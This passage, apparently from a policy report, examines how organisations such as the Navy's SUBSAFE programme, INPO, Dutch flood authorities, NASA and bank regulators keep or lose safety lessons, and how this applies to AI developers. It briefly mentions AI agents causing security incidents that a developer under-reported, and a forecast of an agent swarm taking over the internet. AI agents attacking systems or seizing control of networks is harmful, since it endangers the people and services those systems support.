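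If the numbers are right, the public saw about a third of the events. A standing warning that relies on a company to report its own failures will tend to have gaps like this. The lawsuit may widen them, because it uses figures that OpenAI gave to investigators. NASA's reporting system for pilots was designed to avoid that problem.

The fines would hardly matter to OpenAI. California wants up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total up to $400,000, although the court might count many more violations. An order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests its agents could matter far more.

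### Did the incidents hold attention or become routine?

Attention lasted through the autumn. Four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, journalists were still reporting new cases and a state government was taking its largest step so far. In that time the subject spread from security specialists to chief executives, the White House and a court. This happened without mass casualties, which is evidence against the strong view that only a catastrophe gets officials to act. It is weaker evidence against the claim that only a catastrophe produces binding rules, because the accord was voluntary and the lawsuit relies on existing law.

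There were also early signs of fatigue. By September one trade publication was announcing "yet another" incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The public cannot follow that many, and without a common severity scale nobody can tell how many resemble the July attack and how many are trivial. Some loss of public interest might do little harm if specialists kept studying the reports, as NASA's analysts do in aviation. That would require developers to share what they learn with each other and with an outside party.

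There was also a false alarm in November, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration all had computer failures. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, but said he himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reported ordinary causes for three of them, including a router installation and a software bug. A few more false alarms like this would make it easier to dismiss a real attack. Amodei's forecast carries a similar risk because it has a date. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, many people will conclude that he was wrong, even if better security prevented it.

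All of this happened in less than five months. Flood insurance take-up in Gallagher's data was still rising that soon after a flood, so attention to AI agents could follow the same curve and show no decline by December 2026. Incidents also kept happening, so nobody has yet seen how companies and officials behave during a quiet year.

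## The case for institutions that renew their own memory

In years without an accident, people who run dangerous equipment can lose the habits that an earlier one taught them. Trevor Kletz, who spent 38 years at the British chemical company ICI as a production manager and safety adviser, thought this was why the same accidents kept happening. In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz (1993) argued that companies usually have the knowledge to prevent an accident but fail to use it. People learn from accidents, but they eventually leave and take what they learned with them.

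Writing the lessons down doesn't solve the problem. From 1968 to 1983 Kletz's division of ICI published a monthly safety newsletter that described accidents and their causes. By the mid-1970s about 2,500 copies of each issue were going to people across ICI and to other companies, academics and regulators. The newsletter may have prevented accidents that nobody could count, but 25 years after the last issue, Kletz (2008) found in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* that most of the incidents in its 171 issues were still recurring.

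Supporters of institutional memory therefore want routines that make people face the lesson again, whether or not they go looking for it.

### How organisations forget

Researchers use the term organisational forgetting for an organisation's unintended loss of knowledge or practices. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) describes learning and forgetting as continuous processes. Learning dominates during a crisis and for some time afterwards, but forgetting gradually overtakes it. How well an organisation handles the next crisis therefore depends partly on how much time has passed since the last one.

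The simplest reason institutions forget is that people leave. Much of what they know about handling an emergency is hard to write down, and they may not realise they know it. Their replacements may be too young to remember past accidents. In *Corporate memory matters*, an article for Britain's rail safety body, Morse points out that someone born in 2000 is now in their mid-twenties and knows none of the rail accidents from around the turn of the century.

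Reorganisations speed up the loss of institutional memory. Britain split its national railway into more than 100 companies in 1994. In 2000 a rail shattered near Hatfield and derailed a train, killing four passengers. Investigators found that the industry had cut back track maintenance to save money and that the company in charge of the track had not adequately monitored its contractors.

A lesson can also get lost between the people who learn it and the people who need it. Broekema expects this risk to be lowest when one team learns, stores and applies the lesson, and highest when an outside inquiry draws the lesson and must then get it into the organisation. The prediction is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured it. If it is right, the lessons of the worst disasters may be the easiest to lose, because governments usually set up outside inquiries after them.

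People may forget the reason for a rule even when the rule survives, and then remove a precaution in good faith. Schaffer (2015) gives an example in *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*. A 1987 military specification required buyers to get pipe made to a commercial standard and to have additional tests done. Over the years, the commercial standard made some of its own tests optional and dropped others, but the Navy still required them. Distributors and the Navy's own inspectors wrongly assumed that these tests were no longer needed, and pipe that had missed some of them went into critical systems on submarines.

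Long periods without an accident make precautions look wasteful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. A plant without the precaution would still have an 82% chance of going twenty years without that accident. Twenty safe years are therefore weak evidence about whether the precaution is needed, though a manager could easily conclude from them that the money spent on it had achieved nothing.

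Berman and Wright (2015), in *Organisational Amnesia*, describe how a safety limit can erode. Designers set a cautious limit on how much of a substance a site may hold. Staff go slightly over it a few times without harm, and eventually someone asks to relax the limit because experience suggests it is too strict. By then, the people who assess the request may not know why the designers chose the original figure.

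Managers and inspectors are supposed to notice this kind of drift, but a good safety record can make them complacent too. They may also be watching the wrong numbers. If a company counts how often its engineers repeat a repair, the engineers may leave the job open on paper so that a second visit is not counted as a repeat. Berman and Wright cite earlier research which concluded that an organisation needs an outside check, backed by someone with the power to make it act. They also discuss newer approaches meant to help organisations correct themselves, but say most organisations have yet to work out how to apply them. Their examples mostly come from companies that had already suffered an accident, and gradual decline is easier to see in hindsight.

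Some forgetting is useful, because rules become obsolete as technology changes and staff who must remember too many lessons may struggle to recall the right one in an emergency. A good routine should therefore make people reconsider rules as well as repeat them.

### Four routines

The best-known examples come from very different settings. The US Navy runs a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. American nuclear companies inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Dutch law requires regular checks of the country's flood defences, and families on the Indonesian island of Simeulue pass on a story about a tsunami.

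| Routine | Who must act | How often | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Shipyards, repair firms, Navy engineers and managers | Certification after construction and each major refit, audits of repair firms every two years, training every year | The submarine may not go to sea, and the firm loses its authorisation |
| INPO | Plant operators and visiting inspectors from other companies | Inspection about every two years, a meeting of chief executives every year | Pressure from other companies, higher premiums, and in the worst case a warning to the board and the regulator |
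| Dutch flood law | Regional water authorities and the national government | Reassessment at least every twelve years, a new programme and budget every year | The shortfall becomes public, and the government can intervene |
| Simeulue's tsunami story | Families, and everyone on the coast after a strong earthquake | No fixed schedule | No penalty, until a tsunami comes |

### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS *Thresher*

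On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher*, one of the US Navy's most advanced nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan told Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003) that at least one pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

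The Navy had already seen signs of the problem. During *Thresher*'s last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. They found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out or bring a flooding submarine back to the surface, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. Certification works as follows:

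1. The contract or work order states which SUBSAFE requirements apply.
2. Workers record what they did and which tests they ran, and sign their names. Without these records the Navy will not certify the work, however well someone did it.
3. Reviewers who are independent of the work check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment.
4. The manager responsible for the submarine presents the case for certification to a senior official. An engineering authority and the safety office must both agree, and either can stop the process until someone resolves their concern.
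5. The submarine goes on sea trials. A second review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted operations.
6. In service, anyone who opens a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. The Navy also inspects critical equipment at set intervals.

This arrangement separates the people under pressure to deliver a submarine from those who decide whether it is safe. The manager answers for cost and schedule as well as safety, but only the engineering authority can waive a technical requirement. Thresher Base's *SUBSAFE Program*, a page by a submarine veterans' group, says a submarine must meet the SUBSAFE requirements to submerge.

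The Navy also audits every firm authorised to do repair work on board its submarines, and keeps a firm on the approved list only if the results are satisfactory. Falsifying records can bring heavier penalties. In one case, Navy staff found that a distributor's paperwork did not match the original mill's. The government barred the distributor from further contracts, and its owner went to jail.

The yearly training is meant to remind staff why these rules exist. Sullivan described a session in which staff watch a video about *Thresher*, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. According to Schaffer, everyone from new workers to three-star admirals must take the course each year and pass an exam. On anniversaries, the Navy has invited speakers such as the daughter of a *Thresher* crew member. Other speakers have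 discussed disasters elsewhere, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

This training becomes more important as witnesses die. In *We Will Never Forget*, a report on the shipyard's April 2026 memorial service, Demo (2026) notes that first-hand accounts of the loss are dwindling. Fanta and colleagues linked the end of caution in the Czech villages to the disappearance of living witnesses, and SUBSAFE has now run for more than twice as long as that caution lasted.

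The training also has to compete with current demands. The Navy office that supervises shipbuilding in Newport News urged its whole command to look for more efficient ways to keep up the pace, but to remember that SUBSAFE standards had not changed. Myles (2026) quotes the message in *USS Thresher Legacy with Model Dedication* and reports that the office has put a model of *Thresher* on permanent display as a daily reminder.

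### What SUBSAFE's record can show

Sullivan told Congress that the US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat from 1915 to 1963, or one every three years, and has lost only one since. That submarine, USS *Scorpion*, sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under its SUBSAFE programme. *Scorpion* was not certified, and the Navy believes the programme would not have prevented its loss.

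The comparison overstates what the programme achieved. *SUBSAFE*, a NASA briefing (Lloyd, 2006), lists the sixteen losses by year, and thirteen happened by 1944. The Navy lost three in the nineteen years from 1945 to 1963, or about one every six years, so losses had already become less frequent.

Many of the earlier submarines also sank from causes that better pipework would not have prevented. At least six of the sixteen went down after collisions. Of the three lost after 1944, one had a battery fire and another collided with a warship. Only the third, *Thresher*, sank in the way that SUBSAFE is designed to prevent. Apart from *Thresher*, whose loss led to the programme, the Navy had no such losses in the eighteen years before SUBSAFE either.

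The physical evidence is more persuasive than the count of losses. The newest nuclear submarines were diving deeper than their predecessors, and the Navy had good reason to think that *Thresher* had hundreds of weak joints and a ballast system that could freeze. Without repairs and stricter controls, the Navy would probably have lost more submarines this way. It is harder to tell how much the yearly training and audits have added since the Navy fixed those first faults.

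An episode in 1969 suggests that the audits and inspections helped. The Navy wanted to keep USS *Queenfish* in service for an extra year before its overhaul and tested the submarine first. Lloyd reports that the results were surprisingly poor, which indicated that the existing controls were too weak. The Navy then introduced the regular inspections of critical equipment that it still uses. It had found and corrected a weakness in its safety programme without another sinking, though a review in the mid-1980s later found complacency.

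The Navy also depends on enough people understanding the rules. In 1998, the command responsible for SUBSAFE had an ageing workforce and began recruiting young engineers so that experienced staff could train them before leaving. It hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of only 300. In 2003, Sullivan was still worried that further cuts would leave it with too few technical staff to supervise submarine construction and maintenance.

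### How nuclear companies inspect each other

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged public trust in every American nuclear company, including those that had run their plants well. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year because each knew that a careless competitor could cause an accident that would turn the public and regulators against them all.

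About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other nuclear companies visits each plant for around two weeks. The inspectors watch people at work, look for problems and compare the plant with the best practice they have seen elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It normally keeps these ratings from the public, but shares them with the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant did badly must face peers who know that an accident there could hurt their own businesses.

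The visits also help spread lessons between companies. An engineer who spends two weeks inspecting another company's plant sees how it solved familiar problems and brings those ideas home.

Insurance helps keep plant operators in INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, covers damage to its members' plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Trout notes that NEIL requires its members to join INPO, and their premiums depend partly on INPO's ratings. Requiring inspections is a sensible way for the mutual to counter the moral hazard of insuring the reactors themselves.

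A mutual might hesitate to punish one of its owners, but INPO has shown that an industry body can be tough. Trout, citing the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO took the exceptional step of showing Philadelphia Electric's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the warnings that the company's executives had ignored. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The Commission had ordered the company's Peach Bottom plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

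The case also shows that INPO does not work alone. Its private warnings failed to change the company, and the executives left only after the federal regulator closed the plant. Trout lists the threat of government action, peer pressure and the industry's shared dependence on public trust among the conditions that made self-regulation work. He suggests that frontier AI developers could build on the same conditions. They might share the reputational damage from a rival's disaster, but they would also have to let that rival's engineers watch them work.

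American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, and commentators have judged it very effective. But the federal regulator also demanded better control rooms, more training and new emergency procedures after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience with the same reactors. INPO covered the whole industry from the start, so there are no American plants without its inspections to use as a comparison.

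### A flood standard with a deadline

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm broke through sea defences in the south-west Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government built huge dams and barriers over the following decades. It also introduced laws that require repeated checks on whether the defences are strong enough.

The law sets a standard for each stretch of the main flood defences, expressed as the chance that the stretch will fail and cause a flood in a given year. The standards, which took effect in 2017, range from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000, with a stricter one beside the Borssele nuclear power plant. The government chose them so that by 2050 nobody living behind these defences will have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

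A resident's yearly risk is roughly

P × m × (1 − e)

where P is the yearly chance of a flood, m is the chance that a person who is still there will die in it, and e is the share of residents who get out in time. In an invented example, a flood would kill 1% of the people who stayed, and half the residents would leave beforehand. The yearly chance of a flood must then be no more than 1 in 500 for a resident's risk to stay within the limit. The law sets a stricter standard where a flood would kill many people at once or cause enough damage to justify the extra cost.

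Regional water authorities, which are elected and raise their own taxes, look after most of the defences. At least every twelve years, they must calculate whether each stretch still meets its standard and report the result to the responsible minister, who informs parliament. They must use current information about the dike, the ground beneath it and the water. The exercise therefore reminds people of 1953 and can also reveal dangers that nobody knew about then.

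Each stretch of the flood defences has two thresholds for its chance of failure. When the chance passes the first, the authority must tell the minister and start planning improvements. The second threshold is higher, and the defence should never exceed it. Reinforcing a dike can take many years, so an authority that waited for the second threshold would start too late. Because a calculation triggers the work, it can begin even when nobody is alarmed about floods.

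The national government pays for flood defence through the Delta Fund, which receives more than €1 billion a year on average and by law can only be spent on water management. A government official called the Delta Commissioner proposes an updated programme every year, and the government presents it to parliament with the national budget. For most reinforcement projects, the local authority pays only 10% of the cost, and the national government and the other water authorities cover the rest. An authority can therefore report a weak dike without bankrupting itself.

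Parliament could still change the law or put less money into the fund. The penalties for falling behind are also mild. Central government can instruct a water authority to act, but a dike that fails its assessment does not have to go out of service, as an uncertified submarine does, and the people behind it can't easily move. The authorities expect to strengthen well over 1,000 kilometres of dikes by 2050, so many residents will live behind defences below the new standards for years.

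No flood has caused a comparable disaster in the Netherlands since 1953. In 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes, but the main dikes held. The dams and barriers explain much of this record, and seventy years is a short time to test defences built for floods expected once in thousands of years. The law's main advantage is that it can reveal a weak dike before a flood does.

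### The story of the *smong*

In 1907 a tsunami killed a large part of the population of Simeulue, an island off the west coast of Sumatra. Survivors called it the *smong* and told their children to run to the hills if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. Islanders passed this on in stories, lullabies and songs, without an official programme or budget.

On the morning of 26 December 2004, a huge earthquake struck close to Simeulue. The first waves reached parts of the island's coast within about ten minutes. The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, and even if it had, an official message could hardly have reached the villages in time. People shouted "*smong*" and ran uphill. Seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died. Across Indonesia, the tsunami left more than 160,000 people dead or missing, most of them in the same province as Simeulue.

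The memory had lasted 97 years, much longer than the caution that Fanta and colleagues found in Czech villages. One likely reason is that following the advice takes so little effort. Someone who runs from a tsunami that never comes loses an hour, while a villager who builds further from the river has to carry water uphill every day. The warning sign on Simeulue is also hard to miss, because it is the earthquake itself. It acts as what Broekema calls a retrieval cue, something in a situation that brings the relevant knowledge to mind. Smaller earthquakes gave parents regular occasions to retell the story.

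Geography also helped, because hills stand close to many of Simeulue's villages, whereas people in the flat mainland city of Banda Aceh had to run much further to reach high ground. No one can say how many islanders would have died without the story. But when the water withdrew on other coasts, people stayed to watch or walked out onto the exposed seabed, so it is hard to believe that hills alone saved Simeulue.

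Oral tradition suits a simple lesson that every resident can act on. It could not preserve detailed technical requirements such as SUBSAFE's rules for welding. It also has no auditor to check whether families still tell the story or whether newcomers have heard it.

### Why success is hard to prove

These four cases are well known because they appear to have worked. Nobody has compiled the cases of islands where people forgot a similar song, or followed an old story and went the wrong way. To learn how often such routines succeed, a researcher would need to start with a list of organisations that had adopted them, including the failures, and compare them with similar organisations that had not.

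We can learn little about the value of SUBSAFE's yearly lesson on *Thresher* by comparing American submarine losses with Soviet and Russian ones. The Soviet Union and Russia have lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea since 1963, a worse record than America's. But those four sank after fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover, and their submarines differed from American ones in design, construction and crew training.

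Engineers usually improve the equipment at the same time as managers introduce the routine. Better joints can prevent flooding even if everyone ignores the training video, and a storm barrier holds back the sea whether or not anyone remembers the 1953 flood. The equipment may also depend on the routine, since barriers and joints decay if people stop inspecting them, so even good data might not show how much each contributed.

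With disasters this rare, researchers could learn more from the faults that a routine uncovers in years when nothing goes wrong. The poor test results from *Queenfish* and the weak dikes that Dutch authorities find on a calm day, for example, show people discovering a problem and acting on it without a disaster. But a rise in the number of faults found is as ambiguous as a rise in pilots' reports. To interpret it, outsiders would need to know how thoroughly the inspectors looked, and they can't know that for American nuclear plants because INPO keeps its reports private.

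## Does institutional memory survive long success?

Other organisations had routines much like SUBSAFE and the Dutch flood checks but still repeated old mistakes, usually after a long period without a serious accident. Their records show what weakens such routines.

### How fast organisations forget

Researchers have mostly studied how organisations acquire lessons and, as Broekema complains, paid little attention to how organisations lose them. Rocket launches are one of the few areas where anyone has tried to measure the loss, because a launch clearly succeeds or fails and failures are fairly common. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined launches by companies and governments in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. *Making the Most of Failure*, an article in the magazine *strategy+business*, gives the totals as more than 4,600 launches and 426 failures.

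Madsen and Desai assumed that knowledge gained from experience shrinks by a constant share each year, and estimated the rate that best explained later results. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail again. After one year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If they continued to lose 11% of the lesson from a failure each year, half of it would be gone in about six years and more than two-thirds in ten. Ten years is roughly how long the extra flood insurance lasted in Gallagher's study.

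These estimates may be partly an artifact of the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict each result from the running totals of past successes and failures. The paper tested this method on randomly generated records of 1,000 attempts, with the chance of failure fixed at 1%, so there was no learning to detect. The method still found a statistically significant effect about half the time, when a sound test would do so about 5% of the time.

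Grouping the attempts by the number of earlier failures shows part of the problem. Every group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the attempt after a failure starts a new group. The only failure in such a group therefore always comes when the group's count of past successes is highest. From this pattern, the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely and, in turn, that past failures make it less likely.

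The critics analyzed liver transplants with a safer method, comparing each operation with the next few, and found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure. They did not re-run the launch study, which may have included controls that reduce the problem. Still, its precise figures for forgetting are not well enough supported.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) argues that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and on other goals, such as innovation or efficiency. A serious error makes them focus on safety, but the effect weakens over time and the other goals take over until the next error. The researchers developed the idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on firms that introduced new drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

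Of 146 drug firms, 48 had a serious error during the study period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). An error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a drug the FDA refused to approve, or a new warning on a label. After an error, firms applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, but this extra caution then declined. Polidoro said that no firm in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals.

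Patents and articles are indirect measures of what managers care about. A firm that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and an FDA refusal may force it to run more trials whatever its managers think. The later decline in testing is harder to explain in these ways, although some of it may have happened because the firm had finished investigating the problem.

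### Bridges that fell every thirty years

A whole profession can forget too. In a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents, Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had occurred about thirty years apart. The Dee Bridge in England fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940. Around 1970 two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one in Wales and one in Australia.

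Each bridge was of a type that engineers had come to trust. In early examples of each type, some factor had little effect on whether the bridge stood up. As engineers built longer or lighter versions, that factor became critical, and they had forgotten why the original design was safe. An inspector disliked the design of the Dee Bridge but virtually admitted that he passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well.

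The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest case of forgetting. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had destroyed suspension bridges, so he added stiffening trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the trusses and cables. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* notes that the deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, while that of the George Washington Bridge of 1931 weighed 31,000. Several other slender bridges had already moved alarmingly in the wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour, and its replacement had stiffening trusses.

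The thirty-year interval is based on the dates of five collapses, which give only four gaps, ranging from 28 to 33 years. Sibly and Walker picked these collapses from a much larger set of accidents and offered the timing as a point for discussion. They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but accepted that the pattern could be a coincidence.

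The pattern has since had one proper test. The engineer Henry Petroski predicted that another bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed one, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. None collapsed. Writing in American Scientist (2004), he instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, that swayed so badly under pedestrians that officials closed them. The footbridges fit the account of how engineers forget, since their designers had overlooked the sideways push of people walking. But nobody had predicted that footbridges would fail, and neither one fell. When a bridge in Minneapolis did collapse in 2007, Petroski left it out because undersized steel plates had caused the collapse. A theory is hard to prove wrong when its examples can be adjusted like this, and the next test of his is due around 2030.

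The useful finding, which doesn't depend on the interval, is that each bridge that stands makes the next, more daring one look safer, although nobody has tested the new design. AI developers also build larger versions of designs that worked, so a safety test that suited a small model could miss a problem that only matters in a large one.

### NASA between *Challenger* and *Columbia*

Unlike bridge engineers, who had none, NASA had many routines for reminding itself of past failures. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. After the accident, NASA reorganised the shuttle programme, strengthened its safety staff and revised the formal reviews it held before every flight.

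On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Engineers had known for years about this problem too. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights where that part could be seen.

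Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the shuttle flew 87 missions without a disaster. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 42% chance of 87 safe flights in a row. NASA drew far more confidence from the record than this justified. Each time the shuttle returned safely after being hit by foam, engineers added the strike to the events they considered normal.

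NASA undid some of the post-*Challenger* reforms to save money. In the mid-1990s it handed most of the shuttle's daily operations to a single contractor. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half and assumed the contractor would make up for the safety staff NASA had lost. The remaining safety engineers depended on the programme they were meant to supervise, and the programme decided how much oversight it needed. Investigators found one person holding at least three safety jobs.

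Other routines continued without effect. Managers still held a flight readiness review before each launch, and foam came up repeatedly. But the reviewers relied on the engineers' earlier conclusion that it was acceptable, and details dropped out as each level shortened the briefing for the next. Collecting signatures from everyone responsible also left no one really accountable.

One of the new safety measures made matters worse. After *Challenger*, NASA began sorting faults into those within its past experience, called "in-family", and those outside it, so that unusual faults would get more attention. NASA classed the foam as in-family, so it got less attention. The investigators also thought that the many changes led people at NASA to believe the system was now safe. The memory of past reforms can apparently make an organisation complacent.

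Outsiders noticed the decline. In 1999 an independent team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk and that its safety organisation lacked independence. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. That October, foam from the tank hit and damaged a booster on the shuttle *Atlantis*. Managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier cases and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

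During that flight, engineers who had seen the foam strike on video asked for images of the wing. Managers refused and expected them to prove the shuttle was unsafe, which was hard to do without the images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with SUBSAFE, whose independent engineers can stop a submarine from sailing.

The investigators expected this to happen again, writing that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". Warwick reported that they had no confidence in the shuttle's safety beyond a few years if it depended only on renewed vigilance. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a disaster before it retired in 2011. But 87 safe flights had followed the first set of reforms before the next disaster, so another 22 can't show that the second set worked better.

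### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

NASA lacked an outside inspector with real power, but the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had both the federal regulator and INPO, the industry's inspection body. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the highly pressurized cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

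The acid came from the cooling water, to which operators add boron to control the nuclear reaction. In 1988, after leaks at other plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked every operator of this type of reactor to have a programme for finding and stopping corrosion from this acid. Davis-Besse had one, but its staff left acid deposits on the lid through several refuelling stops. Rust was also clogging air filters so quickly that staff had to change them every couple of days.

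The plant had reminders too. In 1977 a valve there stuck open, much as the one at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later, and in 1985 the plant temporarily lost the water supply to its steam generators. INPO had visited regularly since, and the company's executives attended INPO's meetings. After the discovery, INPO concluded that managers had moved from keeping high standards to justifying minimum ones.

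The federal regulator came close to catching the problem. In August 2001 it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their reactor lids by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the next refueling shutdown. The regulator drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The regulator's inspector general later found that it had made that decision in large part to limit the company's losses.

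So the routines at Davis-Besse continued and kept their legal force, but for years they did not find the hole. Inspectors mostly looked at programmes and performance figures, which were good, and few people looked at the lid. The special inspection found the hole, weeks late but before an accident, because the regulator had asked a narrow question about a particular piece of metal and had the power to insist on an answer.

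### Stress tests that Congress relaxed

Congress can also deliberately weaken a routine. In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required these stress tests every year for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital, so it can't treat the test as a formality.

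Regional banks complained that rules written for the largest banks were too expensive for them. In 2018, nine years after the first stress tests, Congress raised the threshold for yearly tests to $250 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve decide how often to test banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose every two years and gave growing banks time before their first test.

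Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and was due to have its first Fed stress test in 2024. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic failed in May.

The Fed said in its own review that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, but even without the 2018 law, the old test might have missed the danger. The Fed was still testing for something like the last crisis. Its 2022 scenario combined a deep recession with very low interest rates, under which the bank's bonds would have held their value.

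The bank's own tests were no more effective. In 2022 its model showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank more than its limits allowed. Managers then changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which removed the problem from the reports.

Congress did not restore the old threshold after the failures, and the Fed has since moved towards more predictable tests. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on each year's scenarios in advance. Banks had sued over the secrecy, and they have a fair point that outsiders should be able to find errors in the models used to set capital requirements. But a bank that knows the scenarios beforehand can prepare for those instead of for the real risks. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave existing capital requirements in place until 2027 while it considered the changes, so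 the 2026 test could go ahead on schedule without raising any bank's requirement.

### Pandemic plans before COVID-19

Stockpiles mostly fail because somebody stops paying for them. In 2006, when people feared bird flu, California bought three mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirator masks. Five years later, during a budget crisis, the state stopped funding their upkeep to save less than $6 million a year. The federal stockpile handed out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. It spent most of the stockpile's limited budget on drugs and vaccines, including some for anthrax and smallpox. At the start of 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million unexpired respirators.

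Governments continued to run pandemic exercises. In October 2016 more than 900 British officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu pandemic, and they concluded that the country was not ready for one. Civil servants then put much of the follow-up work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In 2019 American officials spent several months on Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. They found that agencies disagreed over who was in charge and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. They finished a draft report in October, about three months before Covid-19 reached the United States.

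Three months was too short to fix much, so Crimson Contagion is weak evidence that officials ignored a warning. Cygnus is stronger evidence because the government had more than three years to act. Both exercises simulated an influenza pandemic, which was also the focus of British plans generally, and the official COVID-19 inquiry criticised Britain for preparing for the wrong pandemic. The exercises found faults, but nobody had to fix them by a certain date, and no minister lost money or authority if they stayed unfixed.

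| Case | What happened to the routine |
|---|---|
| NASA | Budget cuts weakened inspections and safety staff, while launch reviews continued without effect |
| Davis-Besse | Company programmes and outside inspections continued, but for years missed the corrosion |
| Bank stress tests | Congress and the Fed exempted some banks or tested them less often |
| Pandemic stockpiles | Funding lapsed |
| Pandemic exercises | Continued, with much of the follow-up unfinished |

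All of these cases are failures, so we can't tell from them how often such routines fail. But forgetting in the ordinary sense was seldom the main problem. People at NASA remembered *Challenger*, and British officials had a written list of what to fix.

### Which AI safety duties repeat

AI developers had very few recurring legal duties before 2026. By December they had several, alongside a larger number of promises.

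| Source | What recurs | How often | Law or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Review of the developer's published safety framework | Yearly | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Summary for the state of catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Review of the safety framework | Yearly | Law, from January 2027 |
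| Illinois' SB 315 | Audit | Yearly, from 2028 | Law |
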